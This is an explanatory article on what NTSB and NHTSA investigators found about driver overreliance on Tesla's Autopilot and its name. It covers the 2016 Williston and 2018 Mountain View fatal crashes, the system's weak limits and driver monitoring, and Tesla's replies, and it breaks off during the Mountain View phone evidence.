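# What crash investigators found about driver overreliance on Tesla Autopilot, and about its name

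## Who investigates car crashes, and what Autopilot was

The American electric carmaker Tesla sold a set of driver-assistance functions under the name Autopilot. From 2016 to 2019, these could hold a car's speed, keep its distance from the vehicle ahead and steer it within its lane, while the driver remained responsible for watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated three crashes that killed drivers who were using Autopilot: at Williston, Florida, in 2016, at Mountain View, California, in 2018, and at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. Each time, the board included the driver's overreliance on the system in its official statement of cause. A second agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also investigated Autopilot, and in April 2024 it criticised the name as one that may lead drivers to believe the system can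 do more than it can.

### The two agencies

The NTSB investigates accidents in the air, on railways and roads, at sea and in pipelines. According to its report on the Williston crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the board determines probable causes, issues safety recommendations and evaluates how well other government agencies look after safety. It does not write rules for carmakers and cannot order a recall. Each recommendation has a named recipient and a number (H-17-41, for instance, is a highway recommendation from 2017). The board grades the recipient's reply with labels such as "Open—Unacceptable Response", and a bad grade is the only consequence for a company that ignores a recommendation.

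NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, has powers that the NTSB lacks. It sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which every carmaker must meet. These standards tend to come late in a technology's life. Carmakers design and test a new system and decide when to sell it, and NHTSA may write a standard once the technology has matured. Electronic stability control, which reduces loss of traction, began to appear in cars in the 1990s but became compulsory only in September 2011. When the NTSB adopted its report on the Mountain View crash, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), in February 2020, no American standard governed how a car with a system like Autopilot should check that its driver was paying attention.

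NHTSA could still act through its authority over defects. Its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) looks into vehicles already on the road, and if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety, the agency can press the manufacturer for a recall. A system can be defective in this sense without malfunctioning. NHTSA warned in its 2016 enforcement guidance that a semi-autonomous system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not account for the foreseeable case of an inattentive driver having to take it back. NTSB member Jennifer Homendy objected in a statement attached to the Mountain View report that a recall can only follow once a problem has come to light, often after deaths. The full board made much the same complaint in a numbered finding. NHTSA's guidance itself calls for forward-looking analysis to prevent injuries, so the disagreement was mostly about how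 the agency used its authority in practice.

### What an NTSB report is, and what courts may do with it

An NTSB crash report has several parts, which carry different weight. The factual section sets out what investigators measured, downloaded from the vehicles and heard in interviews. The analysis section gives the arguments based on those facts. Next come the findings, a numbered list of conclusions that the board adopts; the Williston report has thirteen. They are followed by the probable cause, a short statement that distinguishes what caused the crash from what contributed to it, and then by recommendations. In the Williston crash, the board named two causes, a truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation", and listed Autopilot's design as contributing to the overreliance.

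Individual board members may attach their own statements to a report, but these bind nobody else, even when colleagues sign them. Board member Christopher Hart criticised the word "Autopilot" in a concurring statement to the Williston report, which the chairman joined, but none of the report's thirteen findings criticises the name.

An NTSB finding of probable cause is not a finding of legal fault. Under federal regulations, the board's investigations have "no formal issues and no adverse parties" and do not determine anyone's liability. The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of a board report on an accident as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from a matter mentioned in the report.

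The Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 835.2 Definitions*, distinguishes the board's accident report, which contains the probable cause, from the factual reports that individual investigators write during the inquiry. The distinction matters in later litigation over Autopilot because courts may admit the investigators' factual reports, but the statute excludes the whole of the board's report, including its factual section. Some litigants get this wrong. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case, *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, in which a federal court in Washington State struck an NTSB report and the passages of an expert's declaration that relied on it. A jury in a damages suit over a Tesla crash could therefore see data that investigators took from the car, but could not learn from the board's report that the board blamed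 overreliance.

### How the car drove

In its crash reports, the NTSB uses "Autopilot" mainly to mean Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) and Autosteer running together. The driver first turned on TACC and set a cruising speed. The car held that speed until its forward camera and radar detected a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane. It then braked and followed at an interval the driver had chosen from seven settings, the closest about 0.9 seconds. When the lane cleared, it accelerated back to the set speed.

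Autosteer ran only while TACC was on, and the driver could turn it on only if the camera could detect lane markings. It turned the steering wheel to keep the car in its lane, usually in the middle, using the painted lines and any vehicle in front. Ultrasonic sensors let it move over slightly when a guardrail or large truck was close alongside. A blue speedometer symbol and a blue steering wheel on the instrument panel showed that TACC and Autosteer were both active.

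Tesla also fitted forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which shared some sensors with Autopilot but were separate from it and available whether or not it was on. Tesla designed them to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. Neither these systems nor Autopilot could reliably identify a vehicle crossing the road from the side. After the Williston crash, ODI asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their emergency braking through model year 2016, and none had designed it to brake for crossing traffic. NHTSA then tested a Tesla Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. The Tesla's emergency braking avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to vehicles cutting across its path.

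Tesla also warned in the Model X manual that TACC might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph when the car it had been following moved out of the way. Low sun, poor visibility and sharp curves could interfere with Autosteer. NHTSA's tests of collision systems went no faster than 45 mph and used only vehicle-shaped targets, so a system could pass without detecting objects that did not look like the back of a car, such as a roadside crash barrier.

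### Why this is Level 2

SAE International, a professional body that writes engineering standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A function that controls only speed or only steering, such as TACC by itself, is Level 1. A system that controls both at once while the driver supervises, such as TACC with Autosteer, is Level 2, or partial driving automation. The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the automation and the traffic, understand what the system cannot do and be ready to take over at any moment. From Level 3 up, the system monitors the road while it is engaged. A Level 2 system can therefore fail to notice a crossing truck and still meet the definition, which leaves only the driver to prevent a crash.

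SAE also uses the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a system should work, such as road type, speed, weather, light and the state of the lane markings. Before drivers could first enable Autosteer, they had to accept an on-screen notice saying it was for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. Yet Tesla told the NTSB that design-domain limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. Tesla also said Autopilot was safe on undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

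The NTSB had taken the opposite view in the Williston report. It reasoned that because Level 2 systems have more limitations than highly automated ones, manufacturers have even more reason to restrict them to suitable roads. SAE's table lists the domain of a Level 2 system as "limited", which fits the NTSB's reading better than Tesla's. But the SAE document is a set of definitions, and a manufacturer can accept all of them without programming its cars to block the system on country roads.

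### Hard limits and soft limits

Much of the argument about Autopilot depends on which limits the software enforced. The Williston investigators called these limits "hard constraints" and those that Tesla only stated, in the manual or on the screen, "soft constraints."

Autopilot had few hard limits. The driver's seat belt had to be fastened, and Autosteer needed lane markings. TACC was limited to 45 mph if the car could not detect a speed limit, to 5 mph over the limit on roads without a centre divider, and, regardless of the posted limit, to 90 mph on divided roads.

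The remaining hard limit was on how long a driver could go without Autopilot detecting hands on the steering wheel. It detected them by the slight turning force, or torque, they put on the wheel, and when it sensed none for long enough it began a series of alerts. On the Mountain View car, a flashing light and a message came first, then a chime 15 seconds later and a second chime 10 seconds after that. If the driver still did nothing for another 5 seconds, the car slowed to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. The time allowed before the first alert changed over the years. On the Williston car it was between one and five minutes above 45 mph, and at lower speeds there was normally no alert. On the Mountain View car it was three minutes under the conditions of that drive. In June 2018 Tesla cut it to 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph, a speed at which the car still travels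 a quarter of a mile in that time.

Torque on the steering wheel is also weak evidence of attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, and according to the NTSB, even a tap on the turn signal or cruise lever reset the count. The system may also miss the light grip of an attentive driver.

The other limits on Autopilot's use were warnings that the car did not enforce. The Model S manual said Autosteer was only for "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver"; a limited-access road is one that traffic joins and leaves by ramps, without crossings or driveways. The manual also called Autosteer a hands-on feature and advised against using TACC on city streets. Its ten pages on driver assistance had sixteen warnings and four cautions, and the later manual for the Mountain View car had more than fifty warnings about Autopilot's limits. Each time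 a driver switched Autopilot on, the car displayed a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel. Drivers could still use Autopilot on a rural highway with farm entrances and side roads, as long as the lane markings were visible.

### Overreliance and complacency

Overreliance means trusting an automated system to do more than it can. Investigators cannot observe trust, so they infer it from drivers' behavior, mainly long periods of inattention or use of the system on roads the maker did not intend it for. Automation complacency is a narrower term for people's tendency to monitor a system less closely when it usually works.

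Both ideas are older than Autopilot, and the NTSB cited the psychologists who developed them. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), defined misuse of automation as overreliance on it, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. They listed workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring. This is a problem for a Level 2 car, because each uneventful mile gives the driver another reason to stop checking.

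Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed existing experiments and found that complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. It affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid failed to flag it, or follow the aid's incorrect advice. It covered automated and decision-support systems in general, so its conclusions apply to drivers only by analogy. For driving specifically, the NTSB could cite a 2018 study by Banks and colleagues, which found that drivers often disengaged, briefly or for long stretches, while the automation was driving.

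NHTSA has defined "misuse" as an operator deliberately disregarding system limits that they know and understand. Parasuraman and Riley use the word more broadly, to include a driver who innocently trusts the car too much. A regulator and a psychologist can therefore agree on the facts of a crash but disagree on whether it involved misuse.

The disagreement matters because "overreliance" can cover three states of mind. A driver may not know that the car cannot see crossing traffic. A driver may know this and carry on regardless. Or a driver may know it and intend to watch the road, but stop paying attention after half an hour without trouble. A misleading name would do its most direct harm to the first driver. Clearer information would also help that driver, but it would do little for the third, for whom better driver monitoring is the more obvious remedy. Software that blocks Autopilot on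 unsuitable roads works whatever the driver believes.

Telling these states apart after a fatal crash is hard, because a car's log records speeds, settings and torque on the wheel but not what the driver understood. Tesla gave the Williston investigators data on 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash. About the manual's warnings, the NTSB could still conclude only that the driver "either did not know of or did not heed" them.

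## Williston, 2016–2017: a driver who may not have known the limits

The driver in the Williston crash was Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old former Navy bomb-disposal technician from Canton, Ohio, who ran a small technology company. He bought his Model S new in 2015 and, according to The New York Times' *Joshua Brown, Who Died in Self-Driving Accident, Tested Limits of His Tesla* (2016), drove it more than 45,000 miles in the first nine months. On 7 May 2016 he finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, left for another in North Carolina, and died 41 minutes into the drive. Tesla called his death the first known with Autopilot active.

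### The crash

At 4:36 p.m., Brown was travelling east on US Highway 27A, a four-lane road with a wide median, in clear, dry weather. An oncoming truck turned left across his two lanes to reach a side road. His car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the speed limit, and went underneath, and the trailer sheared off the car's roof. The car continued for about 910 feet, through a culvert and two wire fences, and broke a utility pole before stopping in a front yard. The truck driver was unhurt.

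The car's log shows no braking or change of steering before the impact. Brown's last input was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds and about 2.3 miles before the crash. Autopilot never detected the truck, so it did not slow the car. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both switched on, but neither activated.

Brown had time to see the truck. The road crests about 1,132 feet west of the intersection, then runs straight and slightly downhill. A car at 74 mph covers that distance in 10.4 seconds, the NTSB's upper limit on the time the two drivers had to react to each other. NHTSA's crash investigators repeated the approach with a similar car and truck. Herrera (2018), in *Special Crash Investigations Program*, reported that a Tesla driver could see the whole truck from 961 feet away. NHTSA's investigators measured 740 feet from the crest to the near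 side of the intersection, or 6.8 seconds at Brown's speed.

Neither figure measures how long the truck was in the Tesla's way. A witness driving behind the truck said the Tesla had already come over the crest when the truck began to turn. The truck driver refused to talk to the NTSB. He first told NHTSA's investigators that he had not seen the Tesla, then that he had started his turn with no car in sight, noticed the Tesla at the crest and thought he had time to finish. If the witness was right, Brown had less than 10.4 seconds to respond after the truck started to move. Even so, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road can stop from 74 mph in roughly 400 feet. The board found that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

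Tesla first explained the crash by saying that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Driver in fatal Tesla autopilot crash was ‘very impressed’* (2016). The NTSB's evidence gives little support to the claim about Brown, because the sun was high and behind him and the witness said that glare was not a problem.

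The board found no sign that either driver was tired, that Brown had taken alcohol or drugs, that anything mechanical had failed, or that the road design was at fault. The truck driver's blood contained THC, the active ingredient in marijuana, but the board could not tell whether it had impaired him. The Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield.

### Thirty-seven minutes on Autopilot

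Almost everything known about Brown's use of Autopilot that day comes from the car's log, which only Tesla had the software to decode. The NTSB objected in a numbered finding to having to depend on Tesla for this, though it did not suggest that any of the data were wrong.

Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. It detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times during those 37 minutes, for a total of 25 seconds, or 1.1 percent of the time. The longest stretch between alerts with no hands detected was nearly six minutes. Brown had set the cruise speed to 70 mph for almost 29 minutes of the drive, but the software held the car to 65 mph on that road. At 65 mph, a car travels about 6.5 miles in six minutes.

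The car's software, firmware version 7.1, allowed this. Above 45 mph, it could let up to five minutes pass before the first warning, regardless of the type of road. The warning came sooner if the road ahead was clear and later if the car was following another vehicle. It was a message on the instrument panel, "Hold Steering Wheel". According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the agency's defect investigation, a chime followed after 15 seconds, then a louder one and the slowdown, at the same intervals as on the Mountain View car.

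The weight of the driver's hands on the wheel was enough to reset the count at any stage. Under version 7.1 a driver could do this as often as he liked. Tesla limited such resets in September 2016 with an update that shut Autosteer off after three warnings.

Brown received the message seven times. On six of those occasions the first chime also sounded, but the second never did. Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017) reports that the car detected hands on the wheel for between one and three seconds after each of the six chimes. So on those occasions Brown left the message on the screen for 15 seconds and touched the wheel only after the chime. The log is consistent with either of two explanations: he may not have been looking at the instrument panel, or he may have learned that he could safely wait for the sound, which would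 mean that he understood this part of the system rather well.

When the NTSB published its evidence in June 2017, a Reuters story in Fortune (2017) reported that Brown had kept his hands off the wheel for long periods despite repeated warnings. His family thought this unfair and argued, in a statement issued through its lawyers, Landskroner Grieco Merriman (2017), that he had answered every prompt, because otherwise the car would have slowed and stopped. The log supports the family's argument, but it also shows that the car required little of the driver.

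### The manual and the roads

Tesla's 2016 Model S manual described suitable roads in several ways. TACC was primarily for "dry, straight roads, such as highways and freeways". Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads" and, on the next page, for freeways and highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". A reader could take the first Autosteer description to include US-27A, which is a highway by name, but the second excludes it because the road has crossroads, business entrances and private driveways.

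Brown spent most of the drive on State Road 24, which fits neither description well. It has two lanes, no centre divider and a speed limit of 60 mph. The software classed it as "non-preferred", but this only capped his set speed at 5 mph over the limit. Brown stopped or nearly stopped in Bronson, where he turned onto US-27A, and then switched Autosteer back on 6.7 miles before the crash. That first part of US-27A had no median either. About a mile later the road became a divided highway, which the software classed as "preferred", and he could then have set any speed up to 90 mph.

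The car therefore gave different guidance from the manual. It restricted Brown a little on State Road 24 and then lifted the restriction on US-27A, although trucks could cross both roads. A driver going by the car's behaviour would have concluded that US-27A was the kind of road Autopilot was made for.

Tesla could have programmed the car to tell limited-access roads from others. The car already used GPS, commercial map data and its camera's reading of speed signs to work out the type of road and its speed limit. The NTSB wrote that a manufacturer whose system cannot detect crossing traffic could make it work only on limited-access roads. The board found that, without such a restriction, the risk of driver misuse remained.

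### What finding 7 rests on

Finding 7 is the board's only conclusion about Brown's state of mind. The log showed that he used Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and went for long periods without touching the wheel. From this the board inferred that he either did not know of the manual's guidance or did not heed it. It concluded that his pattern of use was a sign of "an overreliance on the automation and a lack of understanding of system limitations".

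The board's conclusion that Brown lacked understanding does not follow, because its previous sentence left open whether he never knew the guidance or knew it and ignored it. Not knowing the guidance would probably mean he lacked understanding, but if he ignored it, he may have understood the limits perfectly well.

The NTSB had general evidence that drivers misunderstand such systems, including a 2016 national survey that found gaps in people's knowledge of advanced safety features. This makes it more likely that any given driver was confused, but Brown was an unusual driver, and the board's report does not discuss the public record of what he knew.

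Brown posted about two dozen videos of his car on YouTube, several of them testing Autopilot. In one, from October 2015, he said that a stretch of curving road would be very difficult for the car and that he was filming to show viewers where it did badly. A school friend, Mark Vernon, told The New York Times that Brown knew which hill the system could not handle and "knew all the limitations that it would find". Brown's family said that he answered questions about the car at gatherings in the Tesla store, and that in his videos he stressed that the car was not autonomous and that the driver had to pay attention.

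Brown's friends and relatives are not neutral witnesses, but the videos support their accounts. It is hard to believe that he thought the car could drive itself.

Brown may still not have known that the car might not brake for a truck crossing its path, the limit involved in his death. The weaknesses he is reported to have explored, such as curves and hills, mostly concerned steering, and he could not easily have tested this one. His best-known experience with a truck may even have misled him. In April 2016 he posted a video in which a truck cut into his lane on an interstate and the car, by his account, swerved out of its way. He wrote that he had "not tested the car's side collision avoidance" before and was very impressed. Steering away from a merging vehicle is a different task from braking for a trailer lying across the road, but a driver without an engineer's knowledge of the sensors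 could easily confuse the two. This is a guess, though it fits the evidence at least as well as the idea that he had never learned the rules.

Reading the manual might not have helped. When NHTSA compared Tesla's warnings with those of other makers, it noted that BMW told drivers its system did not slow down for cross traffic. Tesla listed a few situations in which the car might not detect a vehicle and warned broadly that there could be many others. A careful reader would have learned to stay alert everywhere, but not that the car wasn't built to detect a crossing truck.

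"System limitations" in finding 7 can thus mean either the instructions about where to use Autopilot and keeping hands on the wheel, or the things the sensors could not do. Brown plainly broke the instructions, whether or not he knew them. He knew some of the sensors' limits well and may have been quite wrong about others. The finding would have been better supported if the board had said only that his use of the system was consistent with a lack of understanding.

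Overreliance is easier to support, because it can be inferred from behaviour. But in finding 6 the board called steering-wheel torque a poor measure of engagement. A driver can hold the wheel without paying attention, or watch the road for half an hour with his hands in his lap, so 25 seconds of detected torque does not prove 36 minutes of inattention. The last few seconds are better evidence, because a truck was in plain view and Brown did nothing.

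### Why he was not looking

The board also found that Brown was not attentive to the driving task, and that investigators could not determine why. This is finding 8.

The truck driver told the Associated Press that a Harry Potter film was playing in Brown's car. A spokeswoman for the Florida Highway Patrol told the Los Angeles Times in July 2016 that officers had found a portable DVD player in the wreck, but that she did not know whether it had been in use. Brown's family later denied that the car held a Harry Potter film or any device that could play one. The NTSB located a phone, two laptops and several other internet-connected devices that Brown used for work, but its list does not mention a DVD player. His phone records show no call or text near the time of the crash. Examinations of the phone and one of the laptops were inconclusive because both were damaged.

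Herrera listed a laptop, a monitor and a phone among the equipment in the car, along with a computer mount attached to the front passenger seat. The crash had shaken the attachments loose, so nobody could tell where the equipment had been before it. NHTSA's investigators said only that there were several possible sources of distraction.

In finding 8, the board said investigators could not determine the reason for Brown's inattention. Yet its probable cause, which also named the truck driver's failure to yield, attributed that inattention to overreliance. The two statements can be reconciled if finding 8 is about what Brown was doing instead of watching the road and the probable cause is about why he felt free to do it, but the board did not say this explicitly.

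The length of Brown's lapse offers some support for the probable cause. NHTSA cited a General Motors study in which most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less, both with adaptive cruise control alone and with automated steering added. Brown looked away, or failed to take in what he saw, for about seven seconds. NHTSA called distractions of that length uncommon but foreseeable. A driver who is steering can seldom be distracted that long without the car starting to drift. But a laptop or a daydream can also hold someone's attention for seven seconds, and the evidence does not show how much of Brown's lapse was due to trust in the car.

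The board had stronger evidence for its finding about the design. It wrote that the system's "operational design" had contributed to Brown's overreliance because it permitted his long disengagement and let him use Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's own guidance. The warning timings and the road data show this directly, regardless of what Brown believed.

### Hart's statement on the name

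The board adopted the report on 12 September 2017. Two days later Christopher Hart filed a concurring statement, which Chairman Robert Sumwalt joined. Hart agreed with every finding and recommendation but added that Tesla had introduced automation "because we can", without enough thought for the people who would use it.

He wrote first that the manual's warning to use Autopilot only on highways and limited-access roads was ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway. The warning also assumed that people would read the manual. He thought very few owners do, and even fewer people who borrow a car. Some open it only twice a year, to reset the clock. Those who read it may forget or ignore it, and owners impressed by the car may experiment to see how far they can push it.

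Hart cited no research for these points, but there were already public examples of the last one. MIT Technology Review (2015) reported that some owners tried out Autopilot as soon as Tesla released it, taking their hands off the wheel on highways, country lanes and suburban streets. Several posted videos of the near accidents that followed.

In one short paragraph on the name, he wrote that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is controlling the aircraft, but that "Joe and Suzy Public" may conclude from the word that "they need not pay any attention to the driving task". On this view, the comparison with aircraft is accurate but misleading, because most drivers have never learned what an aircraft autopilot leaves to the pilot.

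The argument is plausible, but the Williston crash is a poor example of it. If Brown told his viewers that the car was not autonomous, he had not drawn the conclusion that Hart feared. Knowing what an autopilot does also doesn't seem to be enough protection. Airline pilots get far more training than Tesla owners, yet Insurance Journal's *Family Says Tesla Car Did Not Kill Their Son* (2017) noted that the NTSB had found automation at least partly to blame in several airline accidents, including the 2013 crash of an Asiana Airlines jet at San Francisco.

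Hart drew a second comparison with aviation, this one unrelated to the name. He wrote that airliners will not fly without pilots any time soon, because nobody has found a "graceful exit" for when the automation fails or encounters something its designers did not anticipate. His examples were Sioux City in 1989, where an engine explosion destroyed all three hydraulic systems, and New York in 2009, where birds disabled both engines. He saw the same problem in the last stage of Tesla's warning sequence, when the car stops in its lane. The NTSB had investigated many crashes in which drivers ran into slow or stopped traffic on interstates, most of them after a mile or two of warning signs, and no signs would warn drivers about a Tesla stopped in its lane.

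He did not ask Tesla to change the name. He proposed the remedy the whole board wanted, which was that systems should work only in the circumstances they were designed for, instead of leaving drivers to decide when to use them.

The board's findings, probable cause and recommendations do not mention the effect of the name "Autopilot". The main text of the report describes it as a proprietary name for a set of driver-assistance systems, without evaluating it. The report's closest reference to the subject is a footnote quoting the magazine Consumer Reports, which wanted carmakers to do more to ensure that such systems were "designed, developed, and marketed safely".

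The NTSB made seven new recommendations. The two that mattered most for Tesla went to all six manufacturers that sold Level 2 cars in the United States. H-17-41 asked them to limit their systems to the conditions for which they were designed, and H-17-42 asked them to find a better way to sense whether the driver was engaged. H-17-43 asked two trade associations to tell their members about the importance of such limits. The other four dealt with how the government should check those limits and what data it should collect on automated cars.

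### How Tesla and the family replied

In a blog post on 30 June 2016, which WRAL TechWire reprinted, Tesla had said that Autopilot had been active for just over 130 million miles before this first known death, against one death for every 94 million miles among all vehicles in the United States. A single death is very little evidence of a rate, and drivers mostly used Autopilot on highways, while the national figure covers every kind of road. Tesla also cited the car's on-screen reminder to keep hands on the wheel. In a passage quoted by Traffic Technology Today, it said that Autopilot was off by default and that drivers had to acknowledge that it was in a "public beta phase" before they could enable it.

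These are fair points against the charge that Tesla hid the need for attention, but they don't answer the complaint that the software failed to enforce what the company told its drivers. Sumwalt emphasized that complaint at the board meeting. Fortune's *Tesla's Autopilot Played a 'Major Role' in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017) reports him saying that "system safeguards were lacking" and that the system gave the driver far too much leeway to divert his attention. Tesla answered that Autopilot "significantly increases safety" and said it would evaluate the recommendations. In a statement to ABC News, quoted in Cook's *Tesla's semiautonomous system contributed to fatal crash* (2017), the company promised to continue being "extremely clear" with customers that Autopilot was not a fully self-driving technology. This addressed the part of finding 7 about understanding, but the board's recommendations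 had asked for changes to the software.

Brown's family never blamed Tesla. In their first statement, GlobeNewswire's *Statement of Joshua Brown's Family* (2016), they attributed the crash to the truck and said they hoped his death would lead to safer technology. In a second statement, released the day before the board met, they wrote that they had often heard that the car killed their son, and that this was "simply not the case". They said that for a short time neither he nor the car had noticed the truck. They accepted that new technology carries risks and took pride in the improvements Tesla had made after his death. Their lawyer and Tesla declined to say whether the two sides had reached a settlement.

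The family and the board both accepted that Brown had failed to notice the truck, but they described that failure differently. The family, who had watched him study the car for months, thought he had understood it and missed one truck, as drivers do. The board, which had only his log to go on, concluded that he had trusted the car too much.

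## Mountain View, 2018–2020: a driver who knew where the system failed

The evidence about what Joshua Brown understood was thin, but it is much better for Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple. Huang died on 23 March 2018 in Mountain View, California, when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier while on Autopilot. He had told his wife and a friend that the car tended to steer towards that barrier on his way to work.

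### The last ten seconds

Huang left his son's preschool at 8:59 a.m. and drove south on US Highway 101, a route he took several times a week. At Mountain View the leftmost lane splits off towards State Route 85. He was in the lane next to it, a carpool lane that stays on 101. Between the two lanes is a gore, a 630-foot triangle of pavement that white lines mark as off limits to traffic. It ends at a concrete barrier. In front of the barrier is a crash attenuator, a cushion that collapses to absorb a car's impact.

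NTSB investigators reconstructed the approach from the car's log:

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the attenuator | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 938 feet | 65.7 mph | The Tesla was following a car about 84 feet ahead |
| 5.9 | 560 feet | 64.1 mph | Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees left, towards the gore |
| 4.9 | 466 feet | 63.1 mph | The Tesla still detected the car ahead |
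| 3.9 | 375 feet | 61.9 mph | The Tesla was fully inside the gore, detected no car ahead and began to accelerate |
| 1.9 | 190 feet | 65.3 mph | It was still accelerating |
| 0 | 0 | 70.8 mph | It hit the attenuator |

The turn was slight, and a second later the steering wheel was almost straight again. The car Huang had been following stayed in the carpool lane, so the Tesla soon had nothing ahead that it could detect. TACC then sped up, as it would on an empty road, towards the 75 mph cruising speed Huang had set, 10 mph over the limit. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate, because Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles.

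Huang did not brake or steer. He had an unobstructed view for at least the last 375 feet, with two orange cones beside the gore and a plastic barricade lying on the ground in front of him. A driver who first noticed the danger at that distance and braked hard could have stopped in roughly 320 feet, including reaction time.

The board concluded that Huang most likely would have survived if the attenuator had been working. A Toyota Prius travelling at more than 75 mph had crushed it 11 days earlier, and the Prius driver survived. The California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state's transportation department had not yet replaced the attenuator. Bystanders pulled Huang out before the car's battery fire reached him, but he died in hospital that afternoon.

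The board blamed the left turn on limitations of the software that processed the camera images, but did not establish exactly what had gone wrong. The right-hand line of the gore was worn where the car turned, and the left-hand line was easier to see. Tesla's engineers thought the system had probably either briefly lost its prediction of the lane or picked out the stronger line on the left. Sunlight was also shining towards the camera. According to The Almanac, investigator Don Karol told the board at a public meeting on 25 February 2020 that images from the Autopilot computer might have settled the question, but the crash had damaged the computer too badly to recover them.

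Tesla had released an update on 14 March to improve recognition of faded lane markings. It tried 13 times to send the update to Huang's car, but each attempt failed because of a poor connection. The NTSB did not know whether the new software would have prevented the crash.

### What Huang knew about the interchange

On 19 March, four days before the crash, Huang texted a friend in Chinese that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the Route 85 split (translated). This is the best evidence of what he knew, since he wrote it before anyone had a reason to argue about the crash. The word "again" suggests earlier incidents.

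The car's log supports Huang's account. Investigators examined his drives to work between 9 and 10 a.m. in 15 days of data from the month before the crash and found two similar events, on 27 February and 19 March. Each time, Autosteer turned the car left, and Huang steered it back to the right within two seconds. The car detected his hands on the wheel both times. The log held no GPS positions, so investigators inferred from his usual routes and times that both events happened near the gore. If he had corrected the steering as quickly on 23 March, the day of the crash, the car would still have been about 375 feet from the barrier.

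Sumwalt told the February 2020 meeting that, according to interviews with Huang's family and friends, the car headed for the barrier about seven times in ten when he passed that way. His remark is in the live captions of the meeting, which a member of the Tesla Motors Club forum posted in the thread *Model X Crash on US-101 (Mountain View, CA)*. At that rate, one would expect more than the two events found in 15 days of data, but Huang may not have been on Autopilot in that lane every morning, and the NTSB allowed that other events could have happened outside the hours it reviewed.

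It is less clear whether Huang told Tesla about the veering. Palo Alto Online's *New documents show man killed in fiery Tesla crash reported problems* (2020) describes a letter in which the family's lawyer wrote that Huang had told his wife about it. He also took the car to a Tesla service centre, which kept it from 6 to 12 March. The recorded complaint was about a navigation fault that stopped the cruise control from working, and the staff could not reproduce it. The service adviser did not remember whether Huang mentioned the gore.

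The service centre installed new software on the last day of that visit, but the car turned towards the gore again a week later. So Huang had no reason to think the visit had fixed the problem.

### What Tesla had told him

Huang also knew a good deal about Autopilot in general. He took delivery of the car in November 2017. His family could not say whether he had been trained to use its driver-assistance features, but his wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. She told investigators that he became very familiar with Autopilot and watched YouTube videos about it. She also knew that the car made a sound if he took his hands off the wheel. He belonged to a Facebook group for Model X owners and sometimes posted there about the car's features.

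Tesla warned the driver on the consent screen, which drivers have to accept before using Autosteer for the first time. There, Tesla stated that Autosteer "does not make your vehicle autonomous" and told drivers to use it only if they would watch the road, hold the wheel and be ready to take over. Tesla also explained that it called the feature "Beta", a word for software still in development, to encourage more vigilance. Each time he activated Autosteer, a reminder told him to hold the wheel and be prepared to take over at any time.

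The third was the owner's manual, which contained more than 50 warnings. Nobody knows how much of it he read. Two of the warnings come close to describing what happened at the gore. One told drivers never to depend on Autosteer "to determine an appropriate driving path", and the other listed bright light among the things that could interfere with it.

A driver would have found some of this guidance hard to apply. The consent screen advised against using Autosteer where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". But NTSB investigators who drove the route four days after the crash, at about the same time of day, could see the gore's worn lines. Markings that look adequate to a person may be inadequate for the camera. A driver has no way of knowing this until the car goes wrong, but Huang knew because his had already gone wrong there.

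Board Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg said at the meeting that if a company releases a safety-critical system with known bugs, someone will foreseeably have a problem, and that "Oh, but we warned you" was not a robust safety mechanism. Board member Michael Graham, a former test pilot, complained that the beta label made customers test drivers without the training he had received. Staff told him that Tesla expected to keep using the label for the foreseeable future.

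### The phone and the steering wheel

Investigators recovered diagnostic logs from an iPhone that Apple had given Huang for work. The logs showed that a world-building strategy game was running during the drive and was in the foreground when the car crashed. Older logs showed the same game active during his drive to work on each of the four previous mornings, and the car's log showed that Autopilot was on at those times.

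The phone company's records show that the phone transferred an average of 204 kilobytes a minute in the last eleven and a half minutes, compared with less than 1 overnight. That is close to the NTSB's estimate of 200 for online gaming. Web browsing uses about 250, so the rate alone could not identify a game, but the rate and the logs together make one likely.

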